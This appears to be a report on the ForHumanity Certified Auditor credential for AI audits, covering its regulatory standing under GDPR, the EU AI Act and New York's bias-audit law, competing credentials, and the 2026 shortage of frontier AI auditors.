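A few holders are known by name. Paul Crafer, the career changer, qualified in the EU AI Act in December 2024. Wells Ye, who founded the hiring platform EmployJoy.ai, qualified in CORE on 15 August 2025 and announced it three days later in a press release, *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (2025). BABL AI's auditors hold the New York certificate, but the firm does not say how many there are. These cases cannot support an estimate of the total.

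A customer who saw only the headline of Ye's press release might take the certificate to mean that somebody had audited Ye's platform, which had not yet launched. The release itself presents the certificate as expertise that Ye would use to build the platform, which is a fair use of it. Ye could not audit the platform, because Ye's own company would be the auditee. The CORE exam also does not cover ForHumanity's criteria for hiring tools, which have their own course.

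Bucheli's code of ethics mentions a database for looking up FHCAs, but ForHumanity does not appear to have put a searchable register online. An employer should therefore ask the holder for the certificate, note its scheme and date, and write to ForHumanity to confirm that the person is still in good standing for that scheme. The title alone is not enough, because its wording varies. The caption to a picture of Ye's certificate calls it a "Certificate of Independent Auditor of AI, Algorithm, and Automated Systems", and the press release uses three other versions.

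### What regulators have approved

No regulator appears to have approved a ForHumanity scheme, and none of the main laws its courses cover requires an auditor to be an FHCA.

| Law | Does it require an outside audit? | Who may do the work? | Position of ForHumanity's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | No, certification is voluntary | A certification body with UK accreditation | Submitted by September 2021, no sign of approval |
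| EU GDPR | No, certification is voluntary | An accredited certification body or a data protection authority | Controller scheme submitted, no sign of approval |
| EU AI Act, for hiring systems | No | The system's provider assesses itself | ForHumanity "will submit" them |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year for the largest platforms | An independent organisation with proven expertise | The law has no approval procedure for private criteria |
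| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, a yearly bias audit | An independent auditor | The law has no approval procedure for private criteria |

The UK scheme has waited longest. Carrier and colleagues told NIST in September 2021 that ForHumanity had already submitted it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ForHumanity's *UK GDPR* presents the scheme as a response to the regulator's call for certification schemes, but still lists version 2.6 as "in progress". ForHumanity uses that label freely, so it may be out of date, and the regulator's list is better evidence of the scheme's status.

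In July 2026 the ICO listed three approved schemes under the letters A to H, covering the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and age-appropriate design. Its April 2024 lists for the rest of the alphabet had two more, for legal services and training providers. None of the five belongs to ForHumanity. The age-appropriate design scheme matters most to prospective students because it covers the Children's Code, in which ForHumanity also certifies auditors. A company can use that scheme to get a certificate under the code with the regulator's backing, which an FHCA in the Children's Code cannot offer. The approved schemes are under review following a change in UK data law in June 2025, according to the ICO's *Certification schemes register*.

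In the EU, ForHumanity has submitted its GDPR scheme for controllers to data protection authorities and describes what would follow "if approved". The European Data Protection Board's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, has 17 entries, including Europrivacy, EuroPriSe and a scheme from the Austrian arm of the accounting firm BDO. Anyone can filter the register by scheme owner to check whether ForHumanity's position has changed.

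### The EU AI Act

ForHumanity's course page describes conformity with its AI Act criteria as "the highest form of comprehensive compliance with the Act available". The Act does not support this. It gives legal weight to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, three recognised European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and those for high-risk systems are still in development. ForHumanity worked on its criteria alongside one of the committees involved, but that does not make them harmonised standards.

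It is also unclear what approval would achieve. ForHumanity plans to submit the criteria to the "EU AIDB", probably meaning the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Board advises the Commission and national governments, but the AI Act gives it no power to approve private audit criteria. The GDPR, by contrast, has a formal procedure for approving certification schemes.

ForHumanity also designed the scheme for notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate under EU product law. The Act requires their assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as some medical devices. Providers of hiring software check their own systems. The recruiter in Dublin would therefore be selling a voluntary service, and would have to persuade clients to pay for an outside opinion that the law does not require.

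The deadline for these clients has also been uncertain. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk hiring systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Candidates whose plans depend on the deadline may want to check the Act's current text before enrolling.

### New York's bias audits

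New York City's law makes bias audits compulsory for employers that use automated employment decision tools. The employer must have had the tool audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor must be impartial, with no part in making or using the tool and no financial interest in the company, but does not need a certificate. An FHCA therefore competes with statisticians, law firms' consultants and anyone else who is independent.

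BABL AI, which sells these audits, is the best-documented employer of FHCAs. Its clients run the bias tests themselves and upload documents to an online portal. The auditors inspect samples of the test data, interview staff and watch some of the analysis. The verdict is pass, minor remediations or fail. BABL AI's account shows that FHCAs do this work, but not how often they find a problem, because it omits the number of audits and how many clients received each verdict. The firm also concedes that companies can lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways it cannot detect.

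BABL AI refers to "our audit criteria" and uses a middle verdict, which ForHumanity's yes-or-no system does not have. The firm seems to employ people with ForHumanity's certificate but audit under its own criteria. If so, it may not need a ForHumanity licence, which would explain why it is not on the list of licensees. Its work would then be evidence that an audit firm values the training, but much weaker evidence that the market has adopted ForHumanity's scheme.

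Part of BABL AI's process may also conflict with ForHumanity's required 12-month gap between advising a client and auditing it. When a prospective client has not tested its tool enough to qualify for an audit, BABL AI provides "guidance" and audits the client once it is ready. The requirement probably allows an auditor to tell a client which documents are missing, but not how to fix its bias testing. BABL AI does not describe its guidance in enough detail to show which kind it gives.

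The firm has ties to ForHumanity as well. Its founder, Shea Brown, co-wrote a paper on dataset bias with Carrier and two others. It would be a stronger sign of recognition if an employer without such ties asked for the FHCA in a job advertisement or contract.

### Who checks ForHumanity

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on a White House agreement about AI, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from rules that favour accredited firms. The question is still fair to ask of ForHumanity, because it has many roles in its own system.

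ForHumanity can answer that it does not carry out the audits, that anyone may comment on its drafts, and that outside authorities make the final decision. This design is reasonable and similar to the ICO's own system. *Certification schemes*, published by the ICO, explains that the regulator approves the criteria, the national accreditation service accredits the certification bodies, and those bodies issue the certificates. But ForHumanity's answer depends on outside approval, and five years after its first known submission it does not appear to have any, so for now the main check on its criteria is its own drafting process.

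ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, treats training and certification within one legal entity as a threat to impartiality, but permits the combination with safeguards. The body must keep its certification decisions independent of its training, and examiners may not assess people they have taught within the past two years. The body also may not require candidates to take its own course where equivalent training exists elsewhere.

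ForHumanity does not appear to claim accreditation under this standard. It requires its own Foundations course, and it could argue that nobody else teaches an equivalent because the subject is ForHumanity's own system. That argument would weaken if the universities and commercial teachers ForHumanity offers to license began to run courses. ForHumanity does not explain who writes and marks the exams, so outsiders cannot tell whether lecturers examine their own students. It could easily settle this by publishing an exam policy.

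### What the exams can show

ForHumanity requires exams but no degree, work experience or apprenticeship, so a person can become an FHCA without ever having seen an audit. Carrier's point that specialists would audit in teams partly answers this concern. Open entry also admits people with useful backgrounds that accountancy would exclude, such as disability advocates or recruiters. This is a good reason not to require a degree, but a poor reason to leave out supervised practice, which would help a recruiter at least as much as an accountant. BABL AI seems to agree, because it says all its auditors have carried out risk and bias assessments for other clients.

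The exams also test ForHumanity's reading of the law. This is unavoidable, because an auditor has to know the criteria. Turning a vague legal duty into a list of yes-or-no requirements is also useful. The risk is that the reading is wrong or out of date and that no regulator has checked it.

The January 2026 draft on hiring tools lists three sources of legal obligation for these tools in the EU: the AI Act, the GDPR and an "AI Liability Framework" that sets out who is responsible in the supply chain. The last seems to be the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025 before it became law. A student who memorised the draft would tell clients about a duty that does not exist. The document is only a draft, and the mistake is in the introduction rather than the criteria, but a regulator's review would probably have caught it.

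### Rival credentials

ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. It is open to people who hold an established audit qualification, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA). The CISA normally requires five years of relevant work, although education can replace some of it. The AI exam covers governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques, and is not tied to one organisation's criteria.

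BABL AI sells its own auditor certificate. The programme covers risk assessment, governance and the statistics of bias testing, and requires no earlier audit qualification. BABL AI both teaches and certifies auditors, so it has a conflict of interest much like ForHumanity's, and it also sells audits.

| | FHCA | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | BABL AI's auditor certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | ForHumanity's Foundations course and exam | An existing audit qualification | No earlier audit qualification |
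| Main subject | ForHumanity's criteria for one law or topic | AI audit in general | Assessing and testing algorithms |
| Public price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best suited to | Someone who will work with a ForHumanity scheme | An experienced IT or financial auditor | Someone who wants to learn bias testing |

Nobody can compare the three credentials by number of holders without a total from ForHumanity. The ISACA credential gives employers the most reliable evidence of audit experience, because of what candidates must do before they can sit the exam. The FHCA covers a particular law in more depth. An experienced auditor who needed to learn the AI Act criterion by criterion could sensibly hold both.

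### The shortage of auditors in 2026

In March 2024 Alan Davidson, head of the NTIA, a US federal agency that advises on technology policy, called for a "workforce of AI auditors". He warned that a working audit system could take years to build, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The NTIA's report that month had a section on certifying auditors.

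By late 2026 the most urgent demand was for auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, investors and insurers need to know whether promised safeguards exist, but that many of the details are confidential, so someone independent has to inspect them and publish a conclusion.

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring audits of AI developers. The law measures developers against their own promises, which *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) calls a fairly light requirement. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column by Bramwell (2026), complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. ForHumanity has been training people for something like that profession since 2021, so the complaint suggests that its work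 is little known in this debate.

A Massachusetts bill would go further, with yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' risk practices are good enough. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as demanding as the Massachusetts one. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about internal governance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask". Both work in the field and want it to grow, but neither sells audits.

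The FHCA courses teach some of what these jobs need:

| Work that lawmakers or researchers want | What the FHCA courses offer |
|---|---|
| Checking a developer against its own safety promises | Defining what an audit covers, collecting evidence and reaching a yes-or-no finding, all practised on ForHumanity's criteria |
| Judging whether a developer's risk practices are good enough | General risk management and governance |
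| Verifying protection against theft and tampering | Cybersecurity governance, centred on who is responsible for what |
| Evaluating a model for catastrophic risk | No course description mentions it |

The gap in the last row is partly deliberate. Carrier and colleagues told NIST that they supported testing finished AI systems the way safety investigators test vehicles, but that most such testing fell outside their audit criteria. An FHCA learns to check that a company has tested its system and kept the records, but implementing the Massachusetts bill would take people who can run the tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

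An Illinois audit is a closer match, because it compares what a company promised with what it did. An FHCA would know to ask for logs and procedures and to be wary of a policy document on its own. But the developer would set the promises, which may be much vaguer than a ForHumanity criterion. The auditor would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a log does not prove what the developer claims. An audit firm could reasonably put an FHCA on the audit team alongside someone who has tested frontier models.
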